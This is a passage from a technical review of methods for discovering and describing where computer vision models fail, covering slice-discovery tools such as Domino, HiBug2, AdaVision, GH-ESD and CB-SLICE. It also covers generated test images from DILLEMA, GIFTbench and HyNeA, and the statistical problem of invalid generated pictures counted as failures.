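Here *z*ᵢ is CLIP's list of numbers for photograph *i*, *y*ᵢ is the photograph's correct label, *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's answer, and *S*ⱼ is group *j*. If γ is zero, photographs are grouped by appearance alone, while a very large γ gives groups whose photographs share a mistake but may look nothing alike.

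To name a group, the program averages the CLIP embeddings of the group's photographs and subtracts the average embedding for the class. For a group of misclassified flies, this removes what photographs of flies have in common and leaves what distinguishes the group, such as a flower. The program then picks the phrase that best matches the result from a list of several thousand.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weakness, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weakness came from a subclass that was rare in the training data, a subclass with many wrong labels, or a planted correlation with the class. Domino found 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the right name first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. With planted correlations, a crude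 method that only sorts photographs by correct label and model answer grouped them better than Domino.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a simpler method. For each class, they fit a flat boundary in CLIP's space between the photographs the model got right and those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary runs from easy photographs to hard ones. They then compare specific captions *c*, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass", with a plain one *r*, such as "a photo of a cat". The caption whose (*c* − *r*)/‖*c* − *r*‖ is closest to the hard direction best describes the weakness.

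In one test, they trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the photographs the method flagged as likely errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method linked errors on red wolves to coat colour, and errors on tench, a fish, to whether someone was holding it. The tench result is consistent with Luccioni and Rolnick's finding that ImageNet's photographs of fish include many anglers.

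The method draws only one boundary per class, so it finds only the most prominent weakness, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Both methods also form their groups before checking that the members share anything a person could name. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran two versions of Domino on six ImageNet classes. Some of the descriptions, such as "a photo of setup by banana", were nonsensical or left out the class. These made up 33.3% of the descriptions from one version and 61.6% from the other.

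### HiBug2: tags first, then combinations

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) instead tags the photographs before grouping them. An OpenAI GPT model that accepts images assigns a set of tags to each photograph, and a program then searches for combinations of tags on which the vision model has low accuracy. The tags define each group, so it has a description from the start.

GPT first proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as the object's colour, background clutter and image sharpness. Some proposals come from asking GPT directly, and others from asking it how pairs of photographs differ or what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then lists possible tags for each attribute, extends the list after looking at a sample of the photographs, and tags the whole set.

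The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 20 attributes with four tags each give 80 single tags, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 triples. The program can skip most of them because adding a tag never increases the number of matching photographs. If fewer than ten photographs match a combination, the program drops it and every larger combination that contains it.

Accuracy, by contrast, can rise or fall when a tag is added, so the program can't discard a combination just because the model does well on it. It goes through single tags, then pairs, then triples, and builds each new combination by joining two surviving ones that differ in a single attribute.

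Suppose a model recognises 160 of 200 teddy bears, an accuracy of 80%. These are some of the combinations, with invented numbers:

| Tags | Photographs | Correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 50 | 32 (64%) | kept for the next round |
| pink | 6 | 0 (0%) | dropped, too few photographs |
| white, holding nothing | 25 | 10 (40%) | reported as an error slice |
| white, outdoors | 8 | 4 (50%) | dropped, too few photographs |
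| white, holding nothing, indoors | 20 | 9 (45%) | removed at the end |

Chen and colleagues count a combination as an error slice if accuracy is more than 20 points below the model's average. White bears holding nothing meet this threshold, though white bears as a whole don't. Adding "indoors" to the description raises accuracy slightly, so the program removes the longer description as unnecessarily specific. It never examines white bears holding nothing outdoors, because too few white bears are outdoors. It also leaves out the pink bears, although the model got every one of them wrong.

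The white bear example comes from Chen and colleagues' tests of three classifiers on five ImageNet classes of bear. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, tended to mistake white teddy bears holding nothing for polar bears. Their search was about 115 times as fast as checking every combination of three attributes, and 510 times as fast with four.

The program found 1,086 error slices for the ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on pictures and text. There are fewer separate weaknesses than slices, because one photograph can belong to hundreds of combinations, and a few difficult photographs of bears can produce a long list. A combination can also score badly by chance. If a model is 80% accurate on some combination and ten photographs match it, the model will get five or fewer right about one time in 30. A fixed threshold applied to thousands of combinations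 will therefore flag many that aren't real weaknesses.

Adding photographs from the worst slices to the training data is a better test of whether those slices matter. About 500 such photographs raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. The same number chosen at random raised it to 81.7%, so well over half of the improvement came from having more data. The choice of photographs mattered more for an object detector. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and locates objects, rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with HiBug2's choices but only to 0.655 with random ones.

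Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of the slices across models. Four object detectors shared 86% of these on average, and the three classifiers only 31%. They conclude that detectors fail because some scenes are inherently hard, while classifiers fail because of their training data. That is plausible, but the low overlap may also reflect differences among the classifiers, which included one small network and two models trained on captioned pictures.

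GPT's tags are sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags barely change a slice's average. That is true unless the slice is small, in which case a handful of errors can hide a weakness. In Gannamaneni and colleagues' work, CLIP made enough tagging errors to hide much of a weakness. Whether GPT's tags are accurate enough to avoid this depends on the attribute.

### AdaVision: a person steers the search

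HiBug2 can search only labelled image collections. AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues introduced, searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, and relies on a person to judge the model's answers.

The user starts with a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP retrieves the images that best match it, the tested model processes them, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic. For the next round, the program combines CLIP's numbers for up to three of the marked images, preferably failures, into one arrow *q*ᵢ. It then picks a random point between this and the arrow *q*ₜ for the topic:

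$$q=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)\,q_i+\sin(\lambda\alpha)\,q_t}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here α is the angle between the two arrows, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search uses only the words at λ = 1 and only the images at λ = 0. If the model missed a stop sign half-covered in snow, the next batch is likely to contain more snowy stop signs. A small classifier trained on the user's marks also moves likely failures to the top of the results.

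When a topic stops producing failures, GPT-3, a language model, suggests others. It receives prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of {LABEL}", along with the topics that have yielded the most failures so far. Many suggestions are useless, but the user can skip them.

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, on bananas and brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioner on scenes in kitchens and schools. Each person spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another with a plain version that only searched for the words they typed.

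Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. This partly follows from the design, since searching for images similar to known failures should return more of the same failure. The number of different weaknesses found is more informative. Twelve of the 40 participants found two or more with the full tool, and only one did with the plain version. The other 28 found at most one even with the full tool, so the search still takes some effort.

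The weaknesses included shortcuts and difficult views. ViT-H/14 predicted "microwave" for pictures of kitchen counters without a microwave, and "cauldron" for pictures with witches' hats. Google's detector missed bicycles and stop signs partly covered by snow.

To compare AdaVision with Domino, Gao and colleagues took 30 descriptions from each method, five for each of six classes. They searched LAION-5B for each description, labelled the first 50 images that fitted it, and left out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. They also left out Domino's nonsensical descriptions. The average failure rates were:

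| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" and the class name | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first version | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, second version | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

Gao and colleagues summarise AdaVision's failure rates as two to three times Domino's. The ratios in the table range from 2.2 to 3.9. The result for ResNet-50 is especially good because AdaVision's users had been looking for failures in a different model, ViT-H/14.

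The comparison favours AdaVision, however. Its users could search five billion images, including those from which the test images were drawn, and Gao and colleagues kept the five topics per class with the most failures. Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per class, of which ViT-H/14 got about six wrong. It is nearly impossible to form five meaningful groups from so few mistakes. Even so, Domino's usable descriptions raised ViT-H/14's failure rate to about six times that of the plain prompt, so they were somewhat informative.

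Gao and colleagues also say that their failure rates are orders of magnitude higher than those of the DeepMind pipeline, but the two sets of rates measure different things. Wiles and colleagues often counted only a single rare wrong answer as a failure, and they did so on generated pictures that were easier for the classifier than photographs.

Some of Domino's descriptions were clear but didn't identify the cause of the failures. ViT-H/14 had failed on pictures that Domino described as a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but it failed on only 10% of new images that matched this description. A person using AdaVision would change the topic after seeing the model succeed on most of the new images.

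The users' finds were also good training data. Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of the 30 topics, and compared this with 600 ordinary images of the same six classes. These are the accuracies:

| Test images | Before | Ordinary images added | AdaVision images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 topics, images from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
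| Topics where the repair might do harm | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

More than half of the 18.6-point improvement on the difficult topics also came from ordinary images, and the remaining 8.7 points came from choosing images based on the model's failures. The third row shows whether retraining replaced one shortcut with another. For example, a model that has learnt not to answer "microwave" for a banana on a kitchen counter should still recognise a microwave in a kitchen. The retrained model passed this test, though Gao and colleagues tried only one round of repair on six classes.

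### GH-ESD: testing hypotheses about detectors

Object detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A detector draws a box around each object, and the box normally counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the area the two boxes cover together. A false positive is a box around something else, and a false negative is an object without a correct box. One photograph can contain several of each, so a single description of the whole photograph may not cover the part where the detector failed.

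VISLIX therefore groups the errors by the contents of each box and its immediate surroundings. In one example, a car detector mistakenly detected three barrels, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX then uses GPT-3.5 to generate up to ten rounds of questions for LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, and to summarise the answers as an explanation of the error.

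Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start from possible explanations instead. A language model lists conditions that might make the task hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. It adds others from descriptions of objects in the photographs. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes pictures and text, then checks each condition against each object or error. The program compares its scores for "yes" and "no", *z*:

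$$c=\frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})}+e^{z(\text{no})}}$$

A condition counts as a weakness if errors become more common as *c* rises. The program takes the cases with *c* above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line to the errors in each successive small window. It keeps the condition if the steepest line has a slope greater than 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues introduced this test to filter out conditions that Qwen had wrongly matched to the pictures, but it can go wrong in two ways. First, the steepest of many short lines is often steep by chance. For example, if five cases have evenly spaced values of *c* from 0.90 to 0.92, and only the case with the highest value is an error, the slope is 40. Second, a real weakness can fail the test. If a detector misses 60% of all bicycles lying on the ground, however clear the match, there is no slope.

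A more cautious version uses rank correlation and requires statistical significance. It did about as well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77, and this held after a correction for testing many conditions. On average, testing for a trend improved the F1 score by only 3.7% over a simple threshold on the error rate.

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs. Three experienced researchers studied several models' mistakes and wrote 21 descriptions of errors in detection and 21 of errors in segmentation, the task of outlining objects exactly. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. For detection, an average of 7.3 of the ten best matches in GH-ESD's groups belonged to the right subgroup, compared with 6.3 for HiBug2. When both methods used the same language model, their results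 for the top five matches were almost equal.

GH-ESD's main advantage is that whole sentences can express relations that tags can't, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck" or "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It also reported fewer subgroups than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666. Zhang and colleagues say that 74% of GH-ESD's subgroups were relevant to one of the experts' descriptions, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the relevance, and it may favour GH-ESD's conditions because it wrote them.

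Most of the useful conditions came from the language model's general knowledge. On their own, these found 6.2 of ten correct matches, while the conditions drawn from the photographs found 2.1. GH-ESD therefore resembles PromptAttack's list of conditions, except that a language model writes the list instead of an engineer. A benchmark of weaknesses that experts thought worth writing down probably also favors conditions that a language model would generate from general knowledge.

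### Do the descriptions give the model's own reasons?

In all these methods, something other than the tested model describes the failure. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such descriptions are not connected to how the tested model reached its answer. The descriptions may name something that accompanies the error without causing it, or repeat a bias of the model that wrote them. For one group of women whom a classifier had labelled as men, Domino's keywords included "man", and another method's included "native".

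Their alternative requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier built in two parts. One part estimates the probability of each of a list of concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background". The other part computes the answer from those probabilities alone. A researcher can therefore change one concept and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE scores concept *i* by

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

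where *ĉ*ᵢ is the estimated probability of the concept, *ŷ* is the model's original output, and the other two outputs result from setting the concept to absent or present. *D*KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The program groups the mistakes by their values for the highest-scoring concepts, then reports the concepts that matter most to each group.

One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most land birds appear over land and most water birds over water. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds over water, so the background alone doesn't explain why it got the others wrong. In one group of errors, CB-SLICE found that the model had also wrongly estimated the bird to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the estimated size and a lake in the background together led the model to the wrong answer.

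This explanation is more specific than "water in the background". It accurately describes the step from concepts to answer, but doesn't explain why the first part of the model got the size wrong. Perhaps the water caused that mistake too. The method also needs a list of labeled concepts (112 for the birds, plus the backgrounds) and can't identify a cause that isn't on the list. It works only on concept bottleneck models. Researchers can build one on top of an existing network, but then CB-SLICE explains the new model's errors, which may differ from the old one's.

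Earlier work answers part of the objection. Jain and colleagues decided against using the tested model's own internal representations because a model may have memorised the few old women in its training data and represent new ones quite differently. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that groups formed with CLIP's representations matched the planted subgroups better than groups formed with the trained classifier's own, by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for planted correlations, where the classifier relies on the correlated feature and so must represent it. An outside model is therefore often better at finding a subgroup, but its advantage is smallest when the subgroup is due to a shortcut.

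Engineers can also check an outside model's description on new photographs, as Gao and colleagues did. If the failure rate is high, the description identifies a weakness regardless of its source. Engineers can then collect training images that match the description, even if it leaves out the cause.

### Subgroups missing from the photographs

Searching real photographs avoids image-generation errors such as garbled minivans and lemons that turn into pumpkins, but it can find a weakness only if the collection contains enough examples of it. GH-ESD generated the hypothesis that car detectors struggle with "cars occluded severely by trees", which seems plausible, but there were too few such cars to test it. Zhang and colleagues consider this dependence an inherent limit of the approach.

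The mix of photographs also affects how well a method seems to work. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report that all ten of Domino's best matches were in the right subgroup. Konforti and colleagues report between 5.3 and 7.2 out of ten, depending on the tested model. They took their validation pictures from the training set, where land birds over water are rare, because the official validation set lacks this imbalance and would have given the methods an unrealistic advantage. The tested models also differed, but the rarer subgroup probably accounts for some of the gap.

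HiBug2 also tries to predict error slices outside its image collection. It either replaces one tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute, or prompts GPT to suggest tag combinations that should be hard. Performance on the predicted slices was between 7.6% and 64.6% below the models' overall performance, depending on the task and the method. These predictions are useful for deciding what to photograph next, but testing them requires finding or taking the photographs.

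A larger collection helps, but less than you might expect from its size. Gao and colleagues note that LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP's search gets worse as descriptions become more complex. Metzen and colleagues found 16 photographs of orange minivans in snowy forests in LAION-5B, which would be just enough for HiBug2 to keep that combination.

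Photographs also combine conditions that could each cause a failure. If most of the white teddy bears in a collection are also old and badly lit, searching the collection cannot establish which property confuses the model. Vendrow and colleagues could separate the effect of the grass from that of the missing food only by generating or photographing plates in each combination. Gao and colleagues mention that AdaVision could draw on an image generator as well as a collection of photographs. A generator could supply a hundred pink teddy bears where the collection has six, although somebody would have to check that each image showed a pink teddy bear.

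## Driving scenes, software tests and the problem of invalid images

Someone has to check that generated images match their labels, which gets harder when a program makes hundreds of thousands of them. Software engineers call the general form of this difficulty the oracle problem. To test a program on a new input, the tester has to know the right output. One way around this is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not change the right output. For example, if a photograph shows a car on a foggy street, the right answer is still "car" after the tester changes the fog to snow.

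*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea with ready-made models. Its program edits ImageNet photographs and driving scenes, then counts how often the tested model gets the edited versions wrong. Some earlier tests of driving systems only changed the brightness or rotated the picture. Others needed a separate network for each kind of weather, each trained on its own set of pictures.

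### From a caption to an edited scene

DILLEMA works in five steps. In the first, a captioner, BLIP-2, describes the picture in several sentences, each on a different aspect of the scene. In the second, a language model, LLaMA-2, receives the caption and a description of the tested model's task, and lists the words that could change without changing the right answer. For a classifier that recognises cars, these include the car's colour and the weather, but for a model that labels everything on a road, all the cars and pedestrians must stay.

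In the third step, the language model proposes alternatives for each word, such as "rainy" or "snowy" for "foggy". In the fourth, it writes a new caption, so a grey car on a foggy street becomes a red car on a snowy one. It rewrites the whole sentence because swapping single words can produce nonsense. For example, replacing "tundra" with "desert" in a caption about a snow-covered road would put the snow in a desert.

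In the last step, a diffusion model draws the new caption under the control of ControlNet, an added network that keeps the layout of the original. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes the mechanism in one line:

$$z^{(j)} = F_j\big(z^{(j-1)}\big) + \gamma\, G_j\big(z_c^{(j-1)}\big)$$

*F*ⱼ is a layer of the original diffusion model, which stays frozen. *G*ⱼ is a layer of the added network, whose input *z*_c also contains a control picture, and γ sets how strongly that picture affects the result. In DILLEMA, the control picture shows the edges in the original photograph. The new car therefore has its outline in the same place as the old one, but the generator repaints every surface in the scene.

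The whole procedure takes little compute. Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 edited ImageNet pictures in 96 hours on a single graphics processor, or just under three seconds each.

### Error rates near 50%

For ImageNet, they took 25 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes and edited each one five times. They tested three classifiers of the same family:

| Tested model | Errors on original photographs | Errors on edited pictures |
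|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.26% | 53.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.55% | 45.47% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.47% | 42.33% |

Baresi and colleagues conclude that their tests reveal errors at more than 15 times the original rate. This is hard to accept because the original error rate, shown in the first column, is so low. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet normally gets about 24% of new photographs wrong under the top-1 rule, nearly ten times the figure in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The rate might be low because the photographs came from the training set or because the scoring rule was more lenient. Against a baseline of 24%, the edits would have made errors about twice as common.

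It is also unclear whether the edits caused the errors. Prabhu and colleagues rebuilt their photographs without any edit to measure the effect of the editor alone, but DILLEMA has no such control. Geirhos and colleagues showed that ImageNet classifiers of this kind rely heavily on texture, and a picture redrawn from its edges has new texture everywhere, whatever the caption says. The errors also depended much more on the photograph, or its class, than on the particular edit, such as whether a bird was made red or blue. All five edited versions failed for 33.29% of the photographs, and none failed for 24.85%. If each version had failed independently half the time, all five would have failed for only about 3% of the photographs.

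The driving tests used SHIFT, a set of computer-rendered street scenes, each with a map of what every pixel shows. The tested model, DeepLabV3, has to reproduce that map. On 10,000 edited scenes, its accuracy fell from 99% to 90% on roads, from 97% to 87% on vehicles, and from 97% to 38% on pavements. Its error rate on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points.

The pavement result is the most dramatic but also the least reliable. DILLEMA scores the edited scene against the original map, so if the generator replaces pavement with grass or snow, a correct answer from the tested model counts as an error. Human raters checked whether 100 edited scenes still had their roads, vehicles and pedestrians, but they didn't check pavements. They found the roads intact in 98.9% of the scenes and all the vehicles present, but the pedestrians in only 84.6%, which corresponds to 11 scenes out of 13. Even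 where raters judged the road intact, its edge may not match the original map.

Baresi and colleagues also retrained the models on the edited pictures. DeepLabV3's mean intersection over union, which measures how well its predicted regions overlap with the true ones, rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on edited scenes and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original ones. Accuracy on pedestrians in the edited scenes rose from 38% to 62%. The improvement on the original scenes is more interesting because it can't come from the model adapting to the generator's style.

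The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that retraining raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 52.27% on edited pictures and by 20.19% on the original photographs. The model's error rate was 5.26%, so it couldn't have gained 20 points of accuracy, and the second number may be a relative fall in errors, to about 4.2%. The paper doesn't mention testing on edited pictures that were kept out of training, or comparing the results with retraining on the same amount of ordinary extra data. In the HiBug2 and AdaVision experiments on classifiers, ordinary extra data accounted for more than half of the gains.

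### One apparent failure in six

Baresi and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers to check whether the edited ImageNet pictures still matched their labels. Five people judged each picture, and a verdict counted only if at least four agreed. In a random sample of 300 edited pictures, 299 (99.7%) still showed the labelled object, compared with only 82.7% in a separate sample of 100 that ResNet-18 had misclassified.

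Some difference between these figures is expected, because looking only at failures removes many valid pictures and hardly any invalid ones. A good classifier gets most valid pictures right, so they are left out. An edited picture that no longer shows a goldfish will almost always count as a failure, because the classifier is unlikely to answer "goldfish".

But selection can't explain a difference this large. ResNet-18 failed on 53.29% of all the edited pictures. If 17.3% of those failures were invalid, invalid pictures made up at least 9% of the whole set, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28, but the raters found one. The raters may have been asked different questions about the two samples, or they may have judged one more generously. The 17.3% figure is the relevant one for counting failures, and Baresi and colleagues use it to correct their average error rate from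 47.0% to 38.9%.

### When most of the failures are false

Invalid pictures distort the results more when the tested model is more accurate. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 pictures of a class and 1.45% of them show the wrong kind of object. Nearly all of these 145 invalid pictures will be counted as errors by the tested model. If the model also fails on 1% of the 9,855 valid pictures, it makes about 99 real errors. The search then reports about 244 failures, of which about 60% are false.

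In general, if *g* is the share of invalid pictures and *r* is the true failure rate on valid ones,

$$\text{share of false failures} = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,r}$$

With *g* fixed at 1.45%, the share changes a great deal with *r*:

| True failure rate | Real failures | False failures | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 145 | 94% |
| 1% | 99 | 145 | 60% |
| 10% | 986 | 145 | 13% |
| 50% | 4,928 | 145 | 3% |

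A generator good enough for testing a weak classifier can thus be useless for testing a strong one. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a study by Riccio and Tonella in which human judges more often found error-causing images invalid when the tested system was of high quality. As classifiers improve, generators have to improve faster to keep the share of false failures from rising.

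The 1.45% figure comes from a check of Imagen by Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind. They generated ten pictures for each of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, and about 29 of the 2,000 showed the wrong object. A sample of this size puts the true average between about 1.0% and 2.1%. The figure covers only prompts with one clear meaning. A prompt such as "walking stick", which can mean a cane or an insect, would produce the wrong object more often.

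The 1.45% average probably doesn't apply to most classes, though. The DeepMind team's ResNet-50 failed on only 0.11% of Imagen's Persian cats and 0.48% of its flies. If Imagen drew a different object and the ResNet-50 recognised it, that counted as a failure, so Imagen must have drawn the wrong object far less than 1.45% of the time for these two classes. Its mistakes seem to be concentrated in other classes. In the extreme case, three classes that Imagen could hardly draw would account for all 29 mistakes, and the other 197 classes would be nearly free of them.

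If so, a search across all 200 classes would return a few with very high failure rates, and a person looking at a handful of pictures from each would soon see why. But an engineer can't reliably identify the bad classes from the 2,000-picture check, because a class in which 5% of the pictures are wrong would show no mistakes in ten pictures about 60% of the time.

Subtracting the failure rate for a baseline prompt also helps. If the generator draws the wrong object equally often with and without the added words, those mistakes raise both rates by about the same amount and cancel out. Even if every baseline failure came from a picture of the wrong object, at least 3.6 percentage points of the 4.11% total failure rate for flies on flowers would need another explanation.

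This works only if the extra words don't cause the generator to make invalid images, and sometimes they do. Wiles and colleagues prompted Imagen for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side and got a lemon with no visible saltshaker. A prompt for a ladybug in a plastic bag produced an image that didn't look like a realistic photograph. In cases like these, the longer prompt causes the invalid images, and comparison with the baseline makes them look like classifier failures.

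### Searches that drive a picture away from its label

DILLEMA edits pictures without using the tested model's answers. Many test generators in software engineering instead alter a picture step by step until the model gets it wrong, which is a second way that invalid pictures can arise.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built one such search, known as GIFTbench, to compare three kinds of generator. It starts from a picture that the tested model classifies correctly and makes slightly altered copies by changing the numbers from which the generator drew it. Each copy gets the score

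$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where σᵢ(*x*) is the probability that the tested model gives to class *i*. The program keeps the copies with the lowest scores, combines and alters them again, and stops when a score falls below zero, because the model then prefers a wrong class.

The score doesn't measure whether the picture still shows the right object. Turning a teddy bear into something else lowers the score, and so does finding a view of a teddy bear that confuses the model. Maryam and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a test picture can go wrong. A handwritten 9, for example, may become a clear example of a different digit, or a scribble that isn't a digit at all. Both count as invalid images here.

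The study compared diffusion models with two older kinds of generator, variational autoencoders and GANs, on five classification tasks, and 364 people judged the results. The older generators did well on simple pictures such as digits. On harder datasets, including ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more pictures that fooled the classifier and still showed the right object.

The search with diffusion models may have constrained the pictures less than it needed to. Maryam and colleagues set the guidance weight to 3.5 for the first picture and 1.4 during the search. They write that this helps the altered pictures keep their labels, but they also say that a lower weight makes pictures follow the prompt less closely.

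*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four older tools, none of which uses a text-to-image model. Mzoughi and colleagues ran each tool ten times on three sets of pictures, sampling 1,000 pictures from each set. SinVAD couldn't handle ImageNet, despite their efforts to adapt it, and the ranking of the other tools changed with the difficulty of the pictures. A tool's record on digits is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on photographs. The researchers used a computed similarity measure to assess how natural the generated pictures are, which can't establish whether a person would still recognise the object.

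The 2026 method in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, called HyNeA, replaces trial and error with calculus. It adds a ControlNet-style network to a frozen diffusion model and trains that network afresh for every single test picture. For a classifier, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|A - B\|_F + \text{CE}(\hat y, t)$$

The first term is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the original picture *A* and the altered picture *B*. The second is small when the tested model's output *ŷ* favours a chosen wrong class *t*. The distance term discourages repainting the whole object, which the GIFTbench score does nothing to prevent.

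HyNeA produced the intended wrong answer in every ImageNet test, and typically needed about 16 to 25 queries to the tested model. Mimicry, a search that blends pictures from a GAN, used about 2,500. People then judged pictures from all three methods:

| Method | Still shows the labelled object | Realism (0 to 1) | Rater unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46.3% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
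| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large, and each method contributed 20 pictures. GIFTbench supported only two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bear, so its result is based on four pictures. Only 20 people gave valid answers, and their agreement was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even for HyNeA, about one in five pictures didn't clearly show its label, which is close to the 17.3% for DILLEMA, a very different method.

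The same method also generated driving scenes to test YOLOv8, an object detector. HyNeA changed the detector's output for all of the detections it examined, and GIFTbench did so for 72%. No human judged these scenes, so it is unclear how often the "missed" car was still visible.

GIFTbench and HyNeA both begin with pictures that the tested model gets right. Discarding the pictures it initially gets wrong is a convenient safeguard, since they might be invalid. But this also removes the failures that Wiles and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues were looking for, which occur without anyone altering the picture to cause an error. The failures HyNeA finds are closer to adversarial examples, even if its altered pictures look natural.

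### Removing the invalid pictures

Human review is the most direct remedy, and it takes much less work if testers review only the failures. In the example with 10,000 pictures, that means checking 244. The ImageNet-D benchmark relies on human screening for the same reason. If a longer prompt seems worse than the baseline, the reviewer should check the failures from both, since removing invalid pictures from only one would distort the comparison.

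However, people disagree about doubtful pictures, and some tasks call for experts. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for faults in power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to test for Canadian winters, so it added artificial snow. An ordinary worker could reject a picture in which the snowflakes were obviously pasted on, but only someone who knows power lines could judge whether a fault would still be visible through heavy snowfall.

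That example also exposes a weakness in the usual definition, which counts a picture as invalid if human experts can't confidently recognise and label it. White-outs occur in Canada, and a picture of one could test whether the software reports high confidence when nobody could see anything, even though it can't test whether the software finds the fault.

Comparing models' answers is a way to check pictures without human reviewers. If a second classifier recognises the object, the picture probably shows it, as Metzen and colleagues argued from ConvNeXt-B's correct answers about minivans. This gives some assurance about failures that only one model makes, but it can't separate invalid pictures from real weaknesses that all the models share, which may be the most important ones. For instance, DILLEMA's three ResNets all failed on more than 40% of the edited pictures, and comparing them wouldn't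 show how many of those failures came from invalid pictures.

PromptAttack's median scoring also works when some images are invalid, but it is useless at failure rates of 1%, where invalid images do the most harm.

Ghobari and colleagues trained a filter to do most of the reviewing. For each pair of original and altered pictures, a program computes 13 measures of similarity, some from the pixels and some from the internal features of other networks. A small classifier uses these to estimate whether the alteration is acceptable, and the program accepts the estimate if the classifier's confidence is high enough. A person then labels a few of the uncertain pairs, the program retrains the classifier with those labels, and the cycle repeats until no pairs remain.

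The filter averaged 97.0% accuracy on power-line pictures and a public set of photographs. Asking people about uncertain cases accounted for 7.5 percentage points of that accuracy. In the comparison with older filters, people had labelled between a quarter and three quarters of each set beforehand, so the process was only partly automatic.

A filter with 97% accuracy can still let through too many invalid pictures to test a strong classifier reliably. Ghobari and colleagues report a precision of 96.7%. If that refers to the pictures accepted as valid, 3.3% of them were invalid, more than twice Imagen's error rate on simple prompts. With a true failure rate of 1%, more than three quarters of the remaining failures would be false. The filter is valuable when a large share of the pictures is bad, as with artificial snow, but a person would still need to check a strong classifier's failures.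 The filter also needs an original for comparison, and a picture generated only from a prompt has none.

### What generators draw too often or hardly at all

A set of generated images can pass every validity check and still misrepresent how common things are in the world. By one estimate, about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 crayfish images generated by Imagen and found blue crayfish in 9 of them. All 9 are valid images, since blue crayfish exist.

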